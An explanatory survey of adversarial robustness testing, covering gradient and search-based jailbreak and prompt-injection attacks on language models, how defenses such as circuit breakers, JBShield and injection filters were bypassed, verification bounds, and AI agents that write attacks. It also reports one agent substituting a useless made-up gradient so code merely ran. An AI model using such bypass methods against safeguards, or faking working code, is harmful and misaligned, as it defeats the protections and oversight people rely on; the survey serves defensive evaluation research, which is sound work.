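In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) asked whether the failure of a text attack meant the model was robust. They tested two gradient-based searches, ARCA and GBDA, which could change up to 30 tokens to make a chat model produce a toxic phrase. When the attacker's tokens came after the user's question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, an old model without safety training, and 61% on a chat version of LLaMA. It succeeded 8% of the time on Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained to avoid harmful output. GBDA did worse on all three models, succeeding 1% of the time on Vicuna.

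The attack results on Vicuna could mean either that its training was an effective defense or that the attacks were too weak to find inputs that would have worked. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers built test cases in which a successful input was certain to exist.

The researchers took short passages from Wikipedia and put up to a million different token sequences in front of each. After the word "Barack", for example, GPT-2 almost always continues with "Obama", but it may close a bracket instead if the earlier text contains an opening one. The researchers picked outputs like this that occurred about once in a million tries, then tested whether each attack could find a sequence that produced them. Brute force had already found at least one such sequence for every output.

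| Method | Same number of tokens as the known answer | Ten times as many tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 100% |
| ARCA | 11.1% | 30.6% |
| GBDA | 3.1% | 9.5% |

Brute force scores 100% by construction, since the team kept only cases it had solved. Any lower score means that a search missed an answer known to exist. The gradient may still have helped that search, because random guessing would need about a million tries on average to find an answer this rare. The test used harmless targets on GPT-2, so it showed that the attacks were weak but not that Vicuna could be broken.

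Carlini and colleagues also attacked chat models that accept images as well as text. Running PGD on the pixels avoided the problem of discrete tokens, and it made all four models produce the chosen toxic text every time. The team conjectured that a better text attack would also succeed against safety-trained models. The image result doesn't prove this, because an image can produce embeddings that match no token.

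The conjecture turned out to be right. In tests that Zou and colleagues published a year later, GCG succeeded on 88.7% of harmful requests to the chat model Mistral-7B and 44.5% of those to Llama-3-8B. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports successful attacks on a model with 20 billion parameters, which it describes as a first, but finds that prompts built on one model still transfer poorly to others. The 2023 experiment therefore no longer shows what text attacks can do, but its method is still a good way to check a new attack.

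Gradient-guided search still isn't the best way to attack language models. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) compared many attacks on six models without added defenses. GCG succeeded 49.67% of the time on average, while SeqBreak, which disguises requests with templates and uses no gradient, succeeded 92.5% of the time. The comparison is partly unfair to GCG because three of the models are closed and give an attacker no gradient. On the three open models, the averages were still about 61% and 99%. The categories of attack also had different budgets, so the exact size of the gap matters less than its direction.

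A gradient-free attack that beats a white-box attack is one of the standard warning signs of gradient masking in image classifiers, but in language models this result is normal even without a defense. A tester who finds it on a defended language model can conclude that the gradient attack was too weak, but would have to run the same comparison on the undefended model before attributing that weakness to the defense.

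### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers are a defense that tries to stop a model from completing a harmful answer, whatever the prompt. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argued that a model represents harmful content internally in much the same way however an attacker elicits it. They called the defense "attack-agnostic" because training that disrupts this representation should also protect against new attacks.

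The training uses two sets of text. One contains harmful answers, and the other contains ordinary conversations and refusals that the model should keep handling as before. For each text, let r be the activations in certain middle layers of the original model and r′ the activations in the model being trained. The loss is

c₁ · max(0, cos(r, r′)) on harmful text + c₂ · ‖r − r′‖ on ordinary text

The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training therefore turns the activations for harmful text away from their original direction and leaves the others nearly unchanged. When the trained model starts a harmful answer, its activations shift away from their original direction and the text usually becomes incoherent. The weight c₁ shrinks during training while c₂ grows. Training took 150 steps and about 20 minutes on one GPU.

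Zou and colleagues tested the defense under ten conditions, using harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. The average attack success rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B, with almost no loss of ability on ordinary tasks. GCG's success rate fell to 11.2% on Mistral-7B and 2.5% on Llama-3-8B.

The most informative test was an attack on the embeddings, which directly adjusts the numbers that represent the prompt without requiring them to match any real token. The search is continuous, as it is for pixels, so a failure can't be due to the difficulty of swapping tokens. Zou and colleagues considered such an attacker unrealistically strong because it needs access to the model's internals. The attack succeeded 15.7% of the time on the defended Mistral and 9.6% on the defended Llama, compared with 92.1% and 80.4% on the original models.

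Schwinn and Geisler repeated this test on the two released models later in 2024, with three changes to the attack. They switched to an optimizer based on the sign of the gradient, chose a different starting point, and examined several generated answers for each attack. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, count their findings among the results that set the standard for testing new defenses.

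| Attack on the embeddings | Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original version | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimizer and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| Several answers per attack as well | 100% | 100% |

### How much of the gap was a bad gradient

About half of the increase came from the last change, which doesn't involve the gradient. The model's answer can vary between attempts, and an attacker who wants harmful information needs only one useful answer. Trying repeatedly therefore raises the success rate, as it would against DiffPure's random purification. Counting repeated attempts is fair for jailbreaks, but the 100% isn't directly comparable with the original figures if those relied on a single answer.

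The other half, about 42 percentage points on each model, came from the new optimizer and starting point. Schwinn and Geisler changed both at once, so their results don't show how much each contributed. They did no tuning and reported that the original attack was very sensitive to its learning rate, which multiplies the gradient to set the length of each step. A step based on the gradient's sign, as in PGD, doesn't depend on the gradient's size.

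The defense may therefore have changed the size of the gradient. The original attack had worked well on the undefended models, so circuit breakers clearly made its search harder. Zou and colleagues also noticed that activations often became much larger once the mechanism triggered, although the training didn't aim for this. Larger activations could easily change the scale of the gradient, but confirming this would require measuring the gradients with and without the defense.

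Whether this is gradient masking depends on the definition. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) uses the term for defenses whose local gradient doesn't point usefully towards the nearest adversarial examples. Circuit breakers mostly don't fit this definition, because the improved attack succeeded by following the defended model's own gradient, without a smooth stand-in for the defense or averaging over nearby inputs. Weak optimization is the simpler description, since a standard optimizer fixed the problem with no extra computation, though a badly scaled gradient might count as a mild case of masking.

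The choice of objective was another weakness. GCG and the original embedding attack both try to make the model begin its answer with particular words. *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a post from the group Confirm Labs, found the defended model moderately vulnerable when the attack aimed for different opening words. An objective based on the model's internal activations broke the defense easily, even when the prompt had to read as fluent text. A correct gradient is therefore of limited use if the attack's objective is poorly chosen. The post claims that every attack in the original paper targeted the answer's opening words. This is true of the main gradient attacks, but Zou and colleagues also tried human-written jailbreaks, translated requests and direct changes to the activations.

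*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) casts doubt on the theory behind the defense, that the representation of harmful content doesn't depend on the attack. A single set of optimized embeddings, reused for every request, jailbroke the circuit breakers model on 95% of a test set. The paper suggests that this attack may give harmful requests activations that the defense doesn't recognize. The evidence is mixed, since one of the paper's detectors detected this attack more easily on the defended model than on the ordinary one.

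All of these embedding attacks require access to the model's weights, so they don't show that someone typing into a chat window could defeat circuit breakers. A text attack that uses no gradients later defeated them every time on HarmBench.

### Twelve defenses against attackers that adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defenses, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. They used gradient descent, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search, and attacks written by people. In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model proposes prompts, receives the defended system's responses, and is trained on the resulting scores. In the evolutionary search, a language model repeatedly rewrites the most promising earlier attempts.

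Seven of the defenses are added to an existing model to protect it from prompt injection. Spotlighting marks the trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are filters designed to detect attacks. MELON runs the system a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions. The table compares one fixed attack template with the evolutionary search on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for models that use tools such as email and calendars.

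| Added defense | Gemini-2.5 Pro, fixed template | Gemini-2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed template | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
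| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The GPT-5 Mini results show how misleading a fixed template can be. The template never worked on that model even without a defense, so any defense tested with it would have shown a 0% attack success rate, whereas the search succeeded 75% of the time on the undefended model. A fixed prompt doesn't adapt to the defense or follow a gradient, so gradient masking can't be why it fails. It fails because it was written for older systems or because the defense's developers had seen similar prompts.

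The other five defenses did no better:

- MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, had reported a 2% success rate on AgentDojo, and the search raised it to 96%.
- StruQ, which also uses training against injections, failed in every case the team tried.
- Circuit breakers failed on 100% of the HarmBench requests under the reinforcement learning attack.
- RPO, which adds an automatically optimized safety instruction to the prompt, failed 98% of the time under reinforcement learning and 96% under GCG.
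- Data Sentinel checks whether a passage of text distracts a model from repeating a secret key. Its developers had reported almost no missed attacks, including ones built with GCG, but the new attack bypassed it in every case and made the model perform the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy.

Nasr and colleagues used gradients to attack only one of the 12 defenses, RPO. The gradient attack did almost as well as the best alternative, which gives no sign of masking. The other 11 defenses have no gradient results to compare, so the study can't be used to distinguish masked gradients from the ordinary difficulty of searching text. Nasr and colleagues describe current gradient attacks on language models as unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly.

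The search also succeeded more often when the attacker knew more about the defense. Against MELON on the model Llama-3.3-70B, it succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how the defense worked and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it. The improvement came from a better strategy, and neither version used a gradient.

Some defenses made the search less successful on GPT-5 Mini. With about 80 test cases, the standard error is around five percentage points, so the drop in success rate from 75% to 47% with Spotlighting is probably not due to chance. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise the lower success rates, which is reasonable because their search ran only once, with at most 800 queries per case. PIGuard was among the hardest defenses to bypass on both models, but it also reduced Gemini's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 74%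 to 39%.

Human attackers did even better than the automated search. More than 500 people took part in a prize competition, which shared 29 scenarios with the search. At least one person succeeded in every shared scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favours the humans, since many people attempted each scenario and the search had one run, but the best single participant still had a 75% success rate. With image classifiers, by contrast, simple gradient algorithms find adversarial examples far more reliably than people do.

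Errors can also make an attack look stronger than it is. In tests on StruQ, the reinforcement learning attack got a high score by repeating a string many times, without defeating the defense. Automated judges of harmful content can be fooled in similar ways. Nasr and colleagues say they checked all their successful attacks by hand, so such errors are unlikely to explain the results.

### The same gradient with a better objective

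A 2026 re-evaluation of the defense JBShield shows a gradient attack first failing and then succeeding against it. JBShield checks a language model's activations for two signals, one for toxic content and one for a jailbreak attempt, and flags a prompt only if both are strong. In its original tests on Llama-3-8B, the attack success rate was 0%, even for versions of GCG adapted to the detector.

Derya and Sunar kept GCG's gradient-guided search and changed only the loss. The original attack tried to weaken the toxic signal and strengthen the jailbreak signal, but strengthening either signal makes detection easier. Their first variants didn't bypass JBShield consistently, so a tester who stopped there might have confirmed the original claim. The final version suppressed the model's tendency to refuse and kept the toxic signal low. It succeeded 46.2% of the time on average, and up to 53.4%,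 against the detector alone. It reached 30.7% against the full defense, which also tries to correct the model's behaviour.

JBShield's 0% therefore came from the first attack, which had usable gradients but optimized the wrong objective, and not from gradient masking. Recalibrating the detector with 10 to 50 examples didn't solve the problem, which suggests that the weakness comes from requiring both signals at once.

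Derya and Sunar also proposed a replacement that compares the refusal signal across several layers and token positions and flags unusual patterns. An attack designed with full knowledge of the detector succeeded only 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. They argue that the attacker faces a conflict, because a jailbreak has to suppress the refusal signal while keeping it normal enough to avoid detection. This is plausible, but the 7% comes from an attack by the defense's designers, and JBShield's 0% had also come from a test adapted to the defense. Running the reinforcement learning and evolutionary attacks on the new detector would help show whether the conflict is real or the search was too weak.

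## Why a failed gradient attack does not prove worst-case robustness

When an attack fails, as attacks usually did against Derya and Sunar's new detector, there may be no adversarial example within the budget, or the search may have missed one. The failure alone doesn't show which, because a robustness claim covers every input within the budget and an attack checks only a few of them. A 100-step PGD attack evaluates about 100 images. At a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 brightness levels, which allows about 10³⁷⁸⁰ different images.

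A successful attack leaves no such doubt. Anyone can check an adversarial example by measuring the change and running the model.

### Upper and lower bounds

An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a proof gives a lower bound:

share of images with a proof ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ share of images that survive every attack

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, calculated upper and lower bounds on the robust accuracy of a small network that classifies handwritten digits, at a perturbation budget of 0.1. PGD, a gradient attack, left 88.49% of test images correctly classified. Their verifier, a program that searches for either an adversarial example or a proof that none exists, found more adversarial examples and lowered the upper bound to 85.64%. It proved that 69.19% of the images were robust and ran out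 of time on the remaining 16.45%, so the true figure is between 69.19% and 85.64%.

Combining attacks image by image can lower the upper bound on worst-case accuracy but never raise it. If two attacks each leave 60% accuracy, together they leave between 20% and 60%, depending on how many images both attacks succeed on.

### What a gradient can prove

The gradient at an image does limit how much the loss can rise nearby, provided that the slope doesn't change too quickly. For a smooth loss, Taylor's theorem gives

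L(x + δ) = L(x) + g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where g is the gradient at x and H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, at some point between x and x + δ. Under the ℓ∞ norm, g · δ is largest when every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction of its slope. The total is then ε times the sum of the absolute slopes, written ‖g‖₁. The curvature term is at most ½ε² times the sum of the absolute values in H. Therefore

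L(x + δ) − L(x) ≤ ε‖g‖₁ + ½ε²K

where K is the largest value of that sum anywhere within the budget. One backward pass gives g, but K depends on every point the attacker could reach.

Suppose an image is a single number and the attacker can change it by at most 0.031. Let m be the score of the wrong class minus the score of the correct one, so the model makes a mistake when m is positive. For a change of t, let

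m(t) = −2 − 0.01t + 4 / (1 + exp(−1000(t − 0.02)))

At t = 0, m has a slope of about −0.01 and a second derivative of about 0.008. If the second derivative stayed that small, m could rise by no more than about 0.0003, and the correct class would keep nearly all of its lead of 2. But at t = 0.031, m is about +2 and the model misclassifies the input.

When PGD starts at t = 0, it follows the negative slope to t = −0.031 and stays there, so the tester records the image as robust. A random start would succeed about 39% of the time, because the slope leads toward a successful attack only when t is above roughly 0.007.

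The inequality still holds in this example, but the bound it gives is too loose to be useful. The second derivative reaches about 385,000 just below t = 0.02, and with that value of K, m could rise by as much as 185. A small gradient is reassuring only if the curvature has also been shown to be small throughout the budget, and measuring it only at the image doesn't establish that.

The local measurement is even less informative in a ReLU network. The second derivatives are zero inside each linear piece, but the slope changes abruptly where pieces meet, so this form of the inequality doesn't apply. A proof needs some other bound, for example on how steep the function can become anywhere within the perturbation budget.

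### Adversarial risk and the risk an attack finds

Uesato and colleagues expressed the gap between a test result and the truth in terms of risk. A cautious developer would like to know the highest loss on any possible input, but calculating it would require knowing the right answer for every input. Adversarial risk, which adversarial training tries to lower, is a more practical substitute. It is the highest loss within the budget for each image, averaged over images from the data. Testers usually can't calculate this maximum either, so they use the loss at the one altered image their attack returns. The result can never exceed the true adversarial risk, and the difference is the obscurity that Uesato and colleagues measured for PixelDefend. A developer who keeps adjusting a defense until its test score improves may be increasing its obscurity without lowering its adversarial risk.

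The table shows their results for four other defenses. The first three use ImageNet with a budget of two brightness levels, and the last uses CIFAR-10 with a budget of eight.

| Defense | Accuracy under the usual test | Stronger or alternative attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 15% | SPSA, which uses only loss values | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 36% | Gradient attack with new random draws | 1% |
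| High-level guided denoiser | 75% | PGD on the whole system | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 47% | SPSA | 51% |

The guided denoiser, a network that cleans an image before classification, won the NIPS 2017 contest in which random resizing came second. Its developers reported 75% accuracy in a test they called white-box, but they computed the attack on the classifier alone and then passed the images through the denoiser. The denoiser is differentiable, and ordinary PGD through both networks reduced accuracy to 0%. The 75% therefore came from a poor transfer attack, not from gradient masking.

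Uesato and colleagues recommend asking whether a particular attack would find adversarial examples if they existed, which a tester can often answer from the defense's design. The researchers expected the usual tests to miss adversarial examples for every defense they studied except adversarial training. Their results matched this expectation, although they had picked the defenses as illustrations.

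### Attacks without gradients can fail too

On the adversarially trained network, SPSA found adversarial examples that PGD had missed for only 0.2% of images. This is decent evidence that PGD missed few adversarial examples, but only if SPSA would have found the ones PGD missed.

Small ripples in the loss needn't mislead SPSA, but each pair of points gives it the slope along only one random direction. If SPSA averages n pairs on a CIFAR-10 image, with its 3,072 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between its estimate and the slope it is estimating is about

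√(n / (n + 3072))

A perfect estimate would score 1. With 256 pairs, the score is only 0.28, even though each step requires 512 evaluations of the model.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* ran SPSA with 256 samples for 15 steps on a range of CIFAR-10 networks, including two trained with the published methods Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter.

| Training method | PGD, 25 steps | SPSA | AutoAttack |
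|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Interpolation | 73.5% | 73% | 39% |
| Feature Scatter | 67.5% | 67% | 39% |

PGD and SPSA agreed almost perfectly, and both overestimated robust accuracy by about 30 points. A tester who used SPSA to check for gradient masking would have found nothing wrong.

Even an unlimited transfer attack finds only adversarial examples for a substitute model, and these may not fool the real one. Combining attack types helps, but AutoAttack, which combines gradient attacks with the Square attack, still badly overestimated the robustness of Boytsov and colleagues' random ensembles. Searches can also fail on text. On GPT-2, they missed most of the answers that brute force had already found.

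### Measuring masking by degree

The same study also tried to measure how much masking a network has without designing a new attack for it. One measure compares the change made by a single gradient step with that made by ten steps of PGD. A cosine close to 1 means the two changes point in similar directions, so the first gradient was a good guide. Another measure, the linearization error, is how far the predicted class's logit departs from a straight-line prediction, as a multiple of the logit's actual value.

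The two networks that SPSA had missed stood out on both measures. At 8/255, their cosines were 0.45 and 0.48, compared with 0.65 to 0.77 for nine other published defenses. Their linearization errors were 2.97 and 2.01, compared with at most 0.69 for the other nine.

But PGD fooled an undefended ResNet-18 on every image, even though the network had a cosine of only 0.06 and a linearization error of 3.85. So the measures show how sharply a network's output bends, but they don't predict whether an attack will fail. They are most useful for comparing a defended network with a robust one of the same design, as the study recommends. They sample the bending only at particular points, so a low score can't establish the limit K that a proof would need.

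### How close PGD comes to the exact answer

For some networks, researchers can compare an attack's result with the true worst case. Tjeng and colleagues studied networks built from linear layers and ReLU units. As long as no unit switches between on (passing its input through) and off (outputting zero), the whole network is linear and its maximum is easy to find.

They described each unit with an extra variable s that must be 0 or 1. If the unit's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output v must satisfy

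v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ u · s, v ≤ z − l(1 − s)

These conditions force v to equal z when s is 1 and 0 when s is 0. A mixed-integer solver then looks for an input within the budget that gives a wrong class the highest score. If the solver shows that no combination of input and switch settings satisfies all the conditions, it has proved the image robust.

k switches have 2ᵏ possible settings, but many units can't change state within the budget, so they need no switch. One small convolutional network had 4,804 ReLU units, of which only about 121 were uncertain for a typical image, and the verifier took 3.5 seconds per image. An adversarially trained network of the same design had 546 uncertain units and took 136 seconds.

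The table compares robust accuracy under PGD with the verifier's results. Certified training minimises a provable upper bound on the loss. A single figure in the last column is exact, and a range means the verifier ran out of time on some images.

| Network | Data and budget | PGD | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, certified training | MNIST, 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% |
| Fully connected, adversarial training | MNIST, 0.1 | 90.97% | 90.26% |
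| Small convolutional, certified training | MNIST, 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% |
| Small convolutional, certified training | MNIST, 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% |
| Small convolutional, certified training | MNIST, 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% |
| Small convolutional, certified training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 51.77% | 49.80–50.16% |
| ResNet, certified training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 23.48% | 22.40–22.71% |

This is the best evidence in PGD's favour. PGD's estimate was within about two points of the true value on five of the seven networks, and the verifier found an adversarial example for every image on which PGD had succeeded. But the error grew with the perturbation budget, reaching almost ten points at 0.4.

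PGD mostly missed adversarial examples near the edge of the budget. Tjeng and colleagues explain that PGD succeeds only if it starts at a point where following the slopes leads to an adversarial example. If the nearest one is far from the image, fewer starting points usually lead there. Their test of this explanation gave PGD only one random start per image, so repeated starts would probably have found some of the missed examples. They also warn that training could exploit this weakness by producing a network with many adversarial examples just inside the budget. Such a network would look more robust under PGD than it was.

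The networks in the table were also easy cases for PGD. Verification is fast when few units change state within the budget. The network is then nearly linear in that region, which makes its gradient reliable. PGD's small errors on these networks therefore don't justify trusting it on a network with a jagged loss or a rounding step.

### Why exact answers are rare

Katz and co-authors, who developed an earlier verifier called Reluplex, proved in 2017 that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The idea is that a network can represent a logic puzzle. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, the expression

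1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c)

is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Subtracting a value from 1 represents "not". A network can therefore check a long list of conditions such as "a or b or not c", with some extra units to deal with inputs between 0 and 1. Deciding whether any input meets all the conditions is a standard NP-complete problem.

Finding the highest loss is also NP-hard. A fast attack that found an adversarial example whenever one existed could therefore be used to solve every problem in NP quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible. This result concerns the hardest networks, so it doesn't imply that PGD fails on ordinary ones. But if most computer scientists are right, no general argument can show that an efficient attack finds an adversarial example whenever one exists.

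Faster verifiers avoid the exact search by using a larger, simpler set of outputs that contains every possible output. Any robustness they prove is real, but they can fail to prove robustness that exists. On some small, ordinarily trained digit classifiers, the best of these methods proved robustness only up to less than half the true distance to the nearest adversarial example.

Tjeng and colleagues also showed that changing a network slightly can make it much easier to verify. They set most of the smallest weights to zero in the network whose robust accuracy lay between 69.19% and 85.64%. Ordinary accuracy hardly changed, and the upper bound fell only to 84.97%, but the proven lower bound rose to 81.74%. Most of the earlier gap between the bounds was there because the original network was hard to verify. Low certified accuracy, like high accuracy under attack, may reflect the limits of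 the method used to measure it.

Training a network to be easy to verify can greatly reduce its accuracy. The ResNet in the table had more than 100,000 units, and the verifier reached a conclusion on all but 0.31% of its images. But the ResNet classified only 27% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, while Uesato and colleagues' adversarially trained network classified 47% correctly even under attack.

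### A certificate from random noise

Randomized smoothing, the vote over many noisy copies of an image, provides guarantees for much larger networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the noise is normally distributed and the network gives the winning answer with probability p, which must be above one half, no change with a Euclidean length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

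A change of length r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. In the worst case, the network gives the right answer everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, and the attacker moves the cloud straight towards the other side. The probability of the right answer then falls from p to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

This stays above one half as long as r is less than R. For example, with σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is 0.32. The proof makes no assumption about the network's gradients or curvature.

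The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the network's answer on a single image. It also depends on an estimate of p. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, a tester can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.99993, so the largest radius the tester can certify is about 3.8σ, or 0.95 when σ is 0.25.

At that noise level, the guarantee can't cover the whole ℓ∞ budget of the usual CIFAR-10 test, because changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of 1.74. More noise raises the maximum radius but also hides the image, which usually lowers p. If an image can't be certified, an attack on it might still fail.

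### How much evidence is enough

The case for relying on standard attack suites is partly practical, since they take little compute and everyone can use the same settings. Talluri (2026) reports in *AUTO-ART* that AutoAttack's original evaluation covered more than 50 defended models and lowered the reported accuracy of all but one, often by more than ten points. PGD's results on verified networks suggest that a combination of strong attacks should measure robustness fairly accurately when the gradients are sound.

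That condition is hard to check from the suite's results. Talluri also cites a later attack, Margin Decomposition, that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defense models. A standard suite is reasonable for comparing similar adversarially trained networks, but it gives only weak evidence that a defense with a new component is robust.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues observe in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that few defenses have withstood adaptive attacks and that other researchers quickly refute most papers proposing new defenses. More recently, *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested ways to clean web-shop pages before an AI agent views them. On 60 pages, JPEG compression kept 40.0% accuracy against an attacker who didn't know about it and 8.3% against one who did. Adding random noise kept 39.6% and 12.1%, respectively. The adaptive attack averaged only two noise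 draws per step, so the 12.1% may still overstate the robustness that noise provides.

An adaptive attack gives much better evidence than a fixed suite, but its result depends on the attacker's skill. The researchers who attacked random pruning first tested the wrong version of the defense, and the first attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere exceeded its perturbation budget. Testers also have no clear point at which to stop, because they can always try another loss, more steps or a different starting point, and a later attempt may find an adversarial example that earlier ones missed.

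Accepting only certificates avoids this problem, and it is the correct standard for a claim that no change within the budget can fool a model. It is too strict as a rule for all testing, because most large networks would get no useful score at the usual budgets, and a developer might choose a model that is easy to verify over one that is more robust but harder to verify. Certificates also depend on software, and Talluri reports that a benchmark called SoundnessBench exposed bugs in three established verifiers. Even a correct proof about changes of up to 8/255 does not cover a rotated image or a sticker on a road sign.

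The evidence needed therefore depends on the claim. Adaptive attacks can support a claim that a defense withstands the methods tried so far, especially if independent attackers have made a serious effort. But 46% accuracy under those attacks does not guarantee at least 46% accuracy under every possible attack.

### Automating the search for better attacks

Adaptive attacks take experts time to build, and researchers have begun to test whether AI agents can build them. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) collects 51 implementations of defenses from real research code and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent had to run each defense, make it differentiable, try a single gradient step and then build a full attack. An attack counted as successful if it reduced accuracy to less than half its original value.

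The best agent on real code, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 defenses running and made 22 differentiable. Its single-step attack worked on 13, and its full attack worked on 11, or about 21% of the 51. In one case, an agent replaced a non-differentiable operation with a made-up gradient that added up the input pixels, so the code ran but the gradient was useless. When obfuscated gradients stopped an attack from progressing, the agent never found the right remedy.

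Much of the difficulty came from working with old or messy code. None of the models broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, but an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the simplified defenses. The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are a poor guide to what newer agents can do.

*Claudini* (2026) used an agent based on newer models to write attack algorithms for language models. The agent started with 33 existing methods, then repeatedly modified and tested them. Its best algorithm succeeded every time against the injection-resistant model Meta-SecAlign-70B, while the best earlier automated method succeeded 82% of the time. The paper argues that defenses should, at minimum, be tested with this kind of automated search.

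The agent had developed that algorithm on other models, using random target text, and had never tuned it to Meta-SecAlign. The result is therefore better evidence that agents can improve standard attacks than that they can work out how a particular defense fails. Most of the progress came from combining and tuning known methods. Running on Claude Opus 4.6, the agent reached a best loss of 2.12 on one model when it started with only GCG and internet access, compared with 0.12 when it had the full collection. The agent might do worse against a defense that takes an unfamiliar kind of attack to break.
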